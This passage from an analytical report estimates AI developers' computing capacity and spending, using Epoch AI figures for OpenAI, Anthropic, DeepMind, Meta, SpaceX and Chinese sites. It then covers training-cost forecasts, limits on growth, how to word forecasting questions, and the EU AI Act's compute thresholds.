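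Outsiders can only estimate Anthropic's sales through cloud partners indirectly. Anthropic reportedly paid these partners $360 million as their share of 2025 revenue, about half of its gross margin on the sales. If the gross margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20–40% of the revenue, so sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion. Most of Anthropic's computing in 2025 went to research and training, so Epoch AI concludes that cloud-hosted models used only about 10% of the total. If sales were $1.8 billion, the share would be about 16%.

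In May 2026, Epoch AI thought that including this computing would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total. By September, it had decided that Anthropic's reported bill probably covered it already, so adding it would count the same chips twice. The Microsoft computing missing from OpenAI's total could be as much as 435,000 H100-equivalents.

The choice changes how the two companies compare:

- Counting the computing each developer pays for, Anthropic had 68% as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025.
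- Counting everything that ran each developer's models, it had as little as 55%.
- Counting only what each developer could move to research, it had about 62%, if the 1.4 gigawatts includes cloud-hosted models.

The last comparison is the most useful for judging how large a model each company could train, but the second is better for judging how widely people use the models. After April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of revenue from the models that Microsoft hosts, so there is less reason to count the computing Microsoft uses to host them as OpenAI's.

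### Dividing up Google and Meta

Google and Meta own far more AI chips than their AI labs use. Google rents some to cloud customers, and both companies use others to choose advertisements and recommend content. Their labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, receive part of what remains, but neither company publishes how much.

Epoch AI starts with the chips each company owns, subtracts those that are probably not running yet, and then estimates the lab's share. Its totals include the computing used to serve the labs' models to users.

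| Step, end of 2025 | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, in H100-equivalents | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Lab's share of running chips (90% interval) | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–80%) |
| Rented from other companies | Not included | 91,000 |
| Lab's total (90% interval) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 996,000 (606,000–1.64 million) |

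For Google, Epoch AI could use a statement from the company's finance chief that about half of its machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud. The Cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, Google's main AI model, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. The calculation is:

DeepMind's share = Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + the rest × DeepMind's part of the rest

Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%. Only the even split comes from Google, which didn't specify whether it was measuring power, money or operations.

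Other evidence on DeepMind's share is mixed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.76 billion of costs in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development expenses for the year, and Google probably pays much less per chip-hour. But the amount also covers staff, legal costs and philanthropy. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing. With half going to Cloud, that would leave only 10% for advertising, search, maps and consumer use of Gemini, which seems too little.

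Meta said in early 2025 that its core business would receive most of that year's capital spending, but its AI lab could still have received most of the spending on AI. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI and the other 30% to ordinary equipment for the core business. The core business could then reach 51% of the total by receiving another 21% for recommendation systems. Those systems would use 30% of the AI spending, which would leave up to 70% of it for the lab.

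Analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the computing capacity Meta added that year went to Meta's AI lab. Later in 2025, Meta hired heavily for the lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share may have risen by December. Epoch AI says its range is rough.

These ranges are too wide to rank the developers reliably, since DeepMind could have had more computing than OpenAI or much less. Google's total of nearly 5 million H100-equivalents is still useful for estimating how much computing Google could give DeepMind if it moved chips away from other work.

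Adding company totals together can also count rented chips twice, once for the owner and once for the renter. In May 2026, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites, but by mid-2026 only about 1.1 million were left for its own lab. The rented chips should be listed under Anthropic in a table of users and under SpaceX in a table of owners.

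### Comparing Chinese developers

Comparisons with Chinese developers need extra care because American export controls limit which chips they can buy. Some have Nvidia chips, such as DeepSeek's H800s, while others use domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend. A company may have the money for better chips but be unable to buy them, so spending is a poor guide to how much computing it could obtain.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power from August 2026. Epoch AI estimated the power from cooling equipment in satellite images, and counted a building as operating when the images showed its cooling fans moving. It judged which Ascend chips were inside from company statements and chip availability.

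Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. If its chips are all GB200s, they need about 960 megawatts, and Horinger has about 18% as much power. Horinger's share of Colossus 2's power is therefore two and a half times its share of computing capacity, because Ascend chips do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by only 74%.

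The estimated capital cost of Horinger, $6.4 billion, provides little information about Chinese prices. It works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's figure for a typical American site. The ratio is the same at every stage of Horinger's construction, and also for another Chinese site in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Epoch AI seems to have applied one cost per gigawatt to all of them, so using the $6.4 billion to show that building costs are equal in the two countries would be circular.

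The site at Ulanqab, possibly used by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is also larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 11% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so the 7% figure is not a comparison of the largest site in each country. Neither percentage describes China's total computing capacity.

H100-equivalents may still overstate what China's domestic chips can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. Prices are harder to compare. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* claims that Huawei's system offers about half the value for money of what American companies can buy. This is one person's claim about one system,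 so it is at best a useful starting assumption.

A change in export rules could alter the totals faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would be equivalent to about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

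Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. That computing belongs in an estimate of what the developer uses, but not in a count of chips in China. Satellite images of a data center don't show who is renting its chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing without a measure such as requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Unless a developer or its supplier reports the rented amount, an estimator should list it separately as unknown rather than treat it as zero.

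The market exchange rate is the right one for converting yuan into dollars when the money goes to chips or to computing rented abroad, because companies trade these internationally. Purchasing power parity, a rate based on what money buys within each country, is better for comparing how many researchers or builders a budget can pay for.

Suppose a project costs 700 million yuan for imported chips and 300 million for staff. The market rate is 7 yuan to the dollar, and the purchasing-power rate is 3.5. Converting everything at the market rate gives $143 million. Converting only the staff costs at the purchasing-power rate gives $186 million, a better estimate of what a similar project would cost an American developer at home. Converting everything at the purchasing-power rate gives $286 million, which overstates the cost of the imported chips by a factor of two.

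### Five developers at the end of 2025

The table gives spending for 2025 and capacity on 31 December 2025, the latest date on which Epoch AI's estimates cover all five developers. The spending column has gaps because Google and Meta don't publish their labs' computing costs, and SpaceX's accounts combine cloud computing with other infrastructure. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatts at the end of March 2026 but no figure for December 2025. Epoch AI published two median estimates of SpaceX's H100-equivalents, 615,000 in its announcement and 635,000 in its methodology, which allows for the chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

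| Developer | Main source of computing | Compute spending, 2025 | Power | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mostly Nvidia chips | $16.3 billion (press reports) | 1.9 GW (company figure) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company designs and owns TPUs | – | – | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | Rents Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips | $7.33 billion (accounts) | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
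| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company owns Nvidia and AMD chips | – | – | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Parent company owns Nvidia chips | – | – | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) or 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

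## Forecasting with spending, hardware and operations

An estimate for a single date is more useful to a forecaster who also knows how fast the quantity is growing. Operations, chips and dollars grow at different rates, so a forecast depends on which of them the forecaster extrapolates.

### Dividing up the growth in operations

If a training run costs more and each dollar buys more arithmetic, the two effects multiply:

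growth in operations = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and the end of 2023 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9). They put hardware progress at 1.38 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in operations of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI, however, usually puts the measured growth at 4 to 5 times a year, and at 4.2 for its 63 frontier models since 2018. To reach 4.2, something else must add a factor of about 1.3 a year.

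Number formats probably explain part of it. The 1.38 measures chips' speed in 32-bit arithmetic, but developers moved to 16-bit numbers and then partly to 8-bit, and chips gained special units for multiplying matrices. Cottier and colleagues say in a footnote that these one-time gains would raise the rate, but they did not estimate by how much. A factor of 1.26 a year compounds to about 6 over eight years, so a sixfold gain from formats and matrix units would be enough. That is plausible, since the same two unknowns could change the estimate for MedBERT, the small medical model, by a factor of four. However, such gains run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits doubles peak speed only twice, so a forecaster who extends the 1.26 indefinitely assumes that chip makers will keep finding similar gains.

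The samples also differ. Many of the 41 models used to estimate the cost trend were trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost the researchers had to estimate. Without the TPU models, spending grew 3.0 times a year. Multiplying this by 1.38 gives 4.1, which nearly closes the gap without considering number formats. But that sample has only 22 models, too few to show which explanation is right.

The growth can also be divided without using money:

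growth in operations = growth in number of chips × growth in chip speed × growth in training time

For the 63 models, Epoch AI estimates these factors at 1.69, 1.41 and 1.53 a year. Their product is 3.65, but compute for the same models grew 4.17 times a year. They differ because developers did not disclose all three inputs for every model. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.27 times a year. Missing data can therefore create a gap more than half as large as the one between 3.3 and 4.2. Epoch AI also found that utilisation may have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but it had figures for only 22 models and left this factor out.

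Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

This division shows a limit that is hard to see in a spending trend. If training time keeps growing 1.53 times a year, a 90-day run becomes a 755-day run after five years, and the chips would be out of date before the model was finished. If runs stop getting longer while the other two factors keep growing at the same rates, operations grow only 2.4 times a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7. The amortised cost would grow as before, because it depends on chip-hours, but the acquisition cost would grow much faster.

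### The billion-dollar training run

Steady growth reaches a given target after:

years = ln(target ÷ current value) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Cottier and colleagues used GPT-4 and the trend of 2.4 times a year to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That is an amortised cost. They also published growth rates for the other two measures, so the same calculation gives three dates:

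| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | 2.5 times | June 2023 |
| Rental cost | about $80 million | 2.5 times | December 2025 |
| Amortised cost | $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |

The $80 million figure assumes that renting cost twice the amortised amount, the average ratio in the study. The three dates span almost three and a half years, although every row describes the same model. Two forecasts made in 2023, one putting billion-dollar training runs months away and the other years away, could therefore both have been right if they measured cost differently.

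The starting value is also a large source of uncertainty. The interval for GPT-4's amortised cost runs from $12 million to $160 million, which puts the billion-dollar run in April 2028 at the low end and April 2025 at the high end. Varying the growth rate across its own interval instead gives dates from March 2026 to November 2027. A more precise cost for GPT-4 would therefore have narrowed this forecast more than a more precise growth rate.

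### How the forecast has turned out

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It reached the same $490 million in two ways, once with a rental price of $1.90–2.20 an hour and once with depreciation plus electricity. The number of chip-hours is less certain than this agreement suggests, because it rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, and both calculations use it.

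For July 2025, the amortised trend predicts about $305 million and the rental trend about $670 million. Grok 4 was therefore well above the amortised prediction and well below the rental one. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the record amortised cost grew 2.9 times a year, but the record rental cost grew only 2.2 times a year, because rents had fallen by 2025 and renting no longer cost twice as much as owning. A forecaster who uses amortised cost for one model and rental cost for another will mistake this change in the relative cost of renting for a change in the trend.

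Later published estimates have not gone much higher. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date, in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Taken at face value, that is below the 2.4-fold trend, which would have predicted about $720 million by then.

A record can also stand because nobody has estimated the cost of later models. Epoch AI's chart covers only models with a cost estimate, and in May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it had only limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The record may change as Epoch AI adds models, so the chart is poor evidence that no developer has spent $1 billion.

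Judging by company budgets, however, a training run with a rental cost of $1 billion had probably happened by late 2026, at OpenAI or elsewhere, though no public estimate for a named model confirms it. OpenAI's final run for GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $390 million, or about 6% of what the company spent on computing in 2024. The same share of the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026 would be $2.9 billion. The share could have fallen, since OpenAI now has far more users to serve and may prefer several smaller runs to one very large one. But it would have had to fall below 2% for the company's largest run to cost less than $1 billion.

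Amodei's forecast was more aggressive. In an April 2024 interview, he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. Cottier and colleagues, who report his forecast, take these figures to be amortised costs. GPT-4.5 is a reasonable test of the forecast for 2024, and its estimated cost of $390 million is well short of $1 billion. Combining the highest values that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5's chips, duration and price gives $1.2 billion, so a cost of $1 billion is possible but near the top of the range.

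Under other definitions, he was right or too cautious. At $40,000 per installed chip, the 40,000 to 100,000 H100s behind Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.6–4 billion to buy. Adding experiments and staff to the final run could also bring the total near $1 billion. Nothing published supports a $10 billion run by 2026, which would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's planned computing budget for the year.

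### Money as a ceiling on growth

People have long used dollars to argue that growth in compute must slow down. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year, and expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips. To sustain that growth with hardware improving 1.38-fold a year, spending would have had to grow more than eightfold a year. At that rate, a $5 million cluster in 2018 would have grown into one worth over $200 billion by 2023.

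That pace did not last, but growth continued at 4 to 5 times a year. The hard part of such arguments is working out where the ceiling is. In a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra treated "willingness to spend", the most a developer would pay for one training run, as a separate quantity. A run costing 1% of American GDP was an important threshold in her forecast. In 2022, *AI and Compute*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also predicted that spending growth would slow greatly during the 2020s.

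Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) turned Cotra's threshold into a date. One per cent of GDP in 2021 was $233 billion. The report made two forecasts of when a run would cost that much:

- Extending the growth for all 124 systems in its data, about 3.1 times a year, from the costliest estimate at the time ($3.27 million for Google's Minerva) gave 2032.
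- Its best guess allowed for a slowdown. It started from $380 million in 2025, with growth of 1.6 times a year, and gave 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062.

The $380 million was a good guess, given the later estimate of $490 million for Grok 4. The slower growth rate, 1.6 times a year, looks less accurate. It came from 25 unusually large systems, and a few early outliers, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, made later growth look slower than it was. With a different definition of a frontier model and better cost data, Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4 times a year. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, costs would reach the $233 billion ceiling in mid-2032 at the faster rate and around the end of 2038 at the slower one. The choice of models in the sample therefore changes the date by more than six years.

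It matters just as much whether the ceiling applies to one run or the whole industry. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP and almost 1% of world output. The industry has passed Cotra's percentage, but the most expensive known run is still hundreds of times below it. Most of the industry's spending buys equipment that companies will use for years, and for other work as well as training.

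### Running out of other people's chips

In a more recent argument, the ceiling is measured in hardware. About 16 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if chips took three months to install, or about 12 million if they took six. OpenAI used 10–15% of those in operation. The previous section's estimates for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million.

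Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Because the leading developers started with a small share, they have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips, by taking over capacity that would have gone to somebody else. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Developers can't do this forever, because their share can't exceed 100%:

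future share = current share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^years

Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they quadruple their capacity each year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles to 40% after about two and a half years and passes 80% after five.

The result is sensitive to both growth rates. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing about 2.5 times a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about that rate too. The table shows how this changes the example.

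| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | 20% becomes 40% after | 20% becomes 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 years | 8.8 years |

The dates in the last column are upper limits, since other companies won't give up all their chips. Google and Meta need many of theirs for search, advertising and recommendations, and other developers will compete for the rest.

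Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's computing capacity, their own capacity can grow only as fast as the world's. For capacity to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year if chips become 30% more cost-effective annually, the historical rate Epoch AI uses. In 2025, new capacity grew 2.7-fold while the large cloud companies spent about 70% more, which suggests that each dollar bought 1.6 times as much as the year before. If that improvement continued each year, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold a year. At these two growth rates, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $6–10 trillion in 2029, or roughly 5–10% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

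This is a reason to expect slower growth, not a halt. If the world spent the same $1 trillion every year, it would still add chips, and the chips would keep improving. Even if the amount of computing stayed fixed, developers could use it for new research.

### Whether lenders will pay

Some forecasters expect AI developers to run out of money before they run out of chips. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 forum post, examines whether there will be enough capital to sustain current trends, since frontier companies would otherwise have to spend less on development.

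The best evidence against an early shortage comes from Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the plan: $34.5 billion for TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power.

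Broadcom's guarantee made most of the TPU lending safer, and Google promised to cover part of the losses on the data centres. But investors provided $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without Broadcom's support, charging 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part. The 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates what Broadcom's promise was worth, because borrowers must also repay the supported debt first. Still, some investors were evidently willing to rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

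Rising revenue has since made borrowing easier to justify. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Broadcom and its partners describe the TPU loan as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, or 15 times the debt raised for Anthropic so far.

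Other evidence suggests that money may become tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell more than 30% in October amid worries about debt. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments on computing. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026 but only 1.45-fold in the third, to $16.8 billion. The slower rate is still equivalent to 4.4-fold a year, slightly above the growth in its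 computing bill, so the commitments look affordable only if growth stays close to that pace.

The argument about shares still applies, because lenders can help Anthropic outbid other buyers for chips but can't quickly increase the number that factories produce. Easy credit could even lead developers to reach the limit sooner, by letting the leading ones take over the remaining capacity faster.

### Forecasting from chip counts

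The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, measures compute in hardware instead of money. It starts from about 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025 and projects growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, to 100 million by December 2027. The leading company is projected to control 15–20% of that total, or 15–20 million.

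Counting chips suits this purpose because the scenario depends on how many copies of an AI system a company can run and how many experiments it can do at once. Both depend on the hardware available at a given moment. Converting a dollar budget into hardware would require a price per chip-hour, and those prices have moved unpredictably since 2023.

The world total has so far kept up with the forecast, which implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then and 16 million were running. If the number running grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will reach 100 million at the end of 2027, as forecast.

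The leading company's share is harder to judge. OpenAI had about 11% of the running chips at the end of 2025. It expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. If all the chips were GB200s, 12 gigawatts of IT power would run about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, just below the forecast. The number would be higher with newer chips, and lower if deliveries were late or the 12 gigawatts included power for cooling.

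The largest single sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This record is a leading indicator for training, since a very large run is easier to do at one site. But a site's size sets only an upper limit on the run, because outsiders can't tell from the building whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

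### How fast developers' spending is growing

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing by a factor of about 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of about 3. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and $7.33 billion in 2025, an average increase of 4.1 times a year. The growth has not slowed since. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's computing costs were four times those of a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly five times in the third.

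At these two rates, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's grows by a third each year. The ratio was 45% in 2025, so it should be about 60% in 2026. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill merely equals its third-quarter one, its total for 2026 will be $28.7 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. If the trend continues, the two companies' annual bills would become equal in 2028.

Multiplying these rates by the historical improvement in hardware overstates growth in computing when computing becomes more expensive. In 2026, rents rose, and Anthropic bought part of its computing at short notice for much more than its usual price. If a company spends four times as much as a year earlier and the price of an H100-equivalent-hour has risen by 30%, its computing has grown by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or 3.1. Multiplying by the usual hardware improvement of 1.38 would instead give a factor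 of 5.5.

Prices probably rose because demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3–4 times a year, while demand was growing about 10 times. The same newsletter shows that total capital spending is easy to forecast a few months ahead. Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies it tracks spent $156.1 billion. Forecasts of what that money will buy and who will use it are much less certain.

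### What inputs leave out

Spending, hardware and operations all measure what goes into AI development. A better training method can produce the same model with fewer operations, and none of these measures would show the improvement.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives the commonly quoted estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. If a model took 1e25 FLOP to train in one year, an equally good one would take about 1.25e24 two years later. Multiplying the 2.8 by the 4.2-fold annual growth in operations shows that "effective compute", the operations that the older methods would have needed, grows about 12 times a year. The interval for efficiency alone gives a range of about 8 to 22 times a year.

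Longterm Wiki also says that the cost of training to a fixed level of performance falls tenfold each year. This doesn't follow from the halving time. If better methods cut the cost 2.8-fold a year and cheaper hardware cut it 1.38-fold, the combined reduction would be only 3.9-fold. The tenfold figure may cover a different period or type of model, so any forecast that uses it needs a separate source for it.

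Individual models can differ greatly from any average. A capability forecast based on operations would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 far below Llama 3.1 405B, but at least one comparison judged DeepSeek-V3 as good or better. Forecasts can also overrate a model when its developer spends a great deal on a run that turns out badly.

A company's total computing bill also doesn't show how much goes to training and how much to serving customers. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's total bill grew 3.8-fold, but the minimum left for training, research and internal use grew 4.9-fold, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. A forecast of this spending based on the total bill would have underestimated its growth. If Anthropic now uses new capacity to serve the customers it has been turning away, the same method will overestimate it.

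Research also needs people. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. All three rates are slower than the growth in computing, so each researcher has more chips to use every year. A forecast of inputs can't show whether research speeds up in proportion.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

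"Will a training run cost more than $1 billion before 2027?" sounds precise, but the answer could be yes for 2023 on one definition and still unknown on another. To make a question resolvable, its author has to settle several points in advance:

- the type of cost, and whether it covers only the final run
- the year of the dollars, if the question uses real prices (with 3% inflation, the amortised forecast reaches a billion current dollars about six weeks sooner than a billion 2023 dollars)
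- whether the deadline applies to the end of training, the model's release or the publication of the estimate
- whose estimate counts, on what date, and whether to use its central value or one end of its range
- what happens if nobody publishes an estimate

How a question resolves when nothing is disclosed matters most for closed models. If it resolves as "no", forecasters are partly predicting secrecy. A better approach is to cancel the question, or to ask separately whether a usable estimate will exist.

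Sometimes it is easier to ask about a related quantity that somebody is sure to publish:

| Question | Why it can be resolved | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 July 2027, will Epoch AI's database give an amortised cost of at least $1 billion, in 2023 dollars, for the final run of a model released before 2027? | Names one estimator, one definition and one date | Costly models for which the database has no estimate |
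| Will Anthropic's first annual accounts for 2027 show more than $100 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses? | A listed company has to publish accounts | How much went to training, and how much of the rise came from prices |
| On 1 April 2028, will Epoch AI's central estimate of AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2027 exceed 100 million H100-equivalents, by dense 8-bit peak speed? | Fixes the unit, and leaves three months for sales data | Chips not yet running, and who uses them |

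Anyone writing a question about one developer's computing also has to specify whether it includes models that run on cloud partners' machines. Epoch AI changed its method on this point during 2026. To guard against such changes, question writers can save a copy of the source's method and state that it applies even if the source later revises it. In case the source then publishes only figures based on a new method, they should either name a person to convert them or state that the question will be void.

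## Setting legal thresholds in operations or dollars

A law that gives extra duties to developers of the most powerful AI models needs a rule for identifying those models. Existing laws and bills use operations, computing cost, company revenue or a combination of these. Vague definitions do more harm in a law than in a forecasting question, because a company that counts differently from the regulator can be fined.

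### The European Union's line at 1e25 FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has this figure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

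The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP. A model trained with more than that is normally "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. That much compute costs about $140,000 on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. The model also has to be good at a wide range of tasks, so one that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even at 1e24 FLOP. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

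### What a European provider has to count

Providers may use the counting method or the hardware method, both described in the guidelines, or another method. The result must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. An operation counts the same in any number format.

A developer can meet that margin more easily than an outsider. If someone knows the chip-hours and number format and assumes 40% utilisation, and the actual utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the true compute is within 25% of the estimate. Epoch AI's "confident" label, the most precise of its three, allows estimates to be off by a factor of three.

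The boundary lies between the final training run and full development compute:

| Activity | Counts toward the 1e25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Writing training data that isn't public, including examples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Writing training data that is publicly accessible | No |
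| Training a larger model that teaches this one (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluation and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Because of the last row, a provider using the hardware method should multiply by MFU rather than by a reading from the chip's own counters. With full recomputation, using the counter reading would make the total a third too high.

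DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how much the list can matter. The counting method gives 9.7e24 FLOP for its pre-training, 3% below the 1e25 line. That figure leaves out attention, which added about 8% to Llama's total, and all of V4-Pro's post-training, so the full count is probably above the line. DeepSeek wouldn't have to include the training of V4's specialist teacher models, but it would have to include the operations used to generate any unpublished training data with them.

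Providers must estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise they must keep monitoring the total, since later reinforcement learning could raise it above the threshold. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

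### Modifying somebody else's model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can become the provider of a new one. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3e25 FLOP, or $18 million of H100 time at $2 an hour. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach this threshold.

If the company can't find or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3e24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For very large models, this fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule. For example, a company that used 5e24 FLOP to modify Llama is below the limit because Meta published enough to calculate the original total, but it would have become a provider if Meta had kept that information secret.

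### Whether the European line should move

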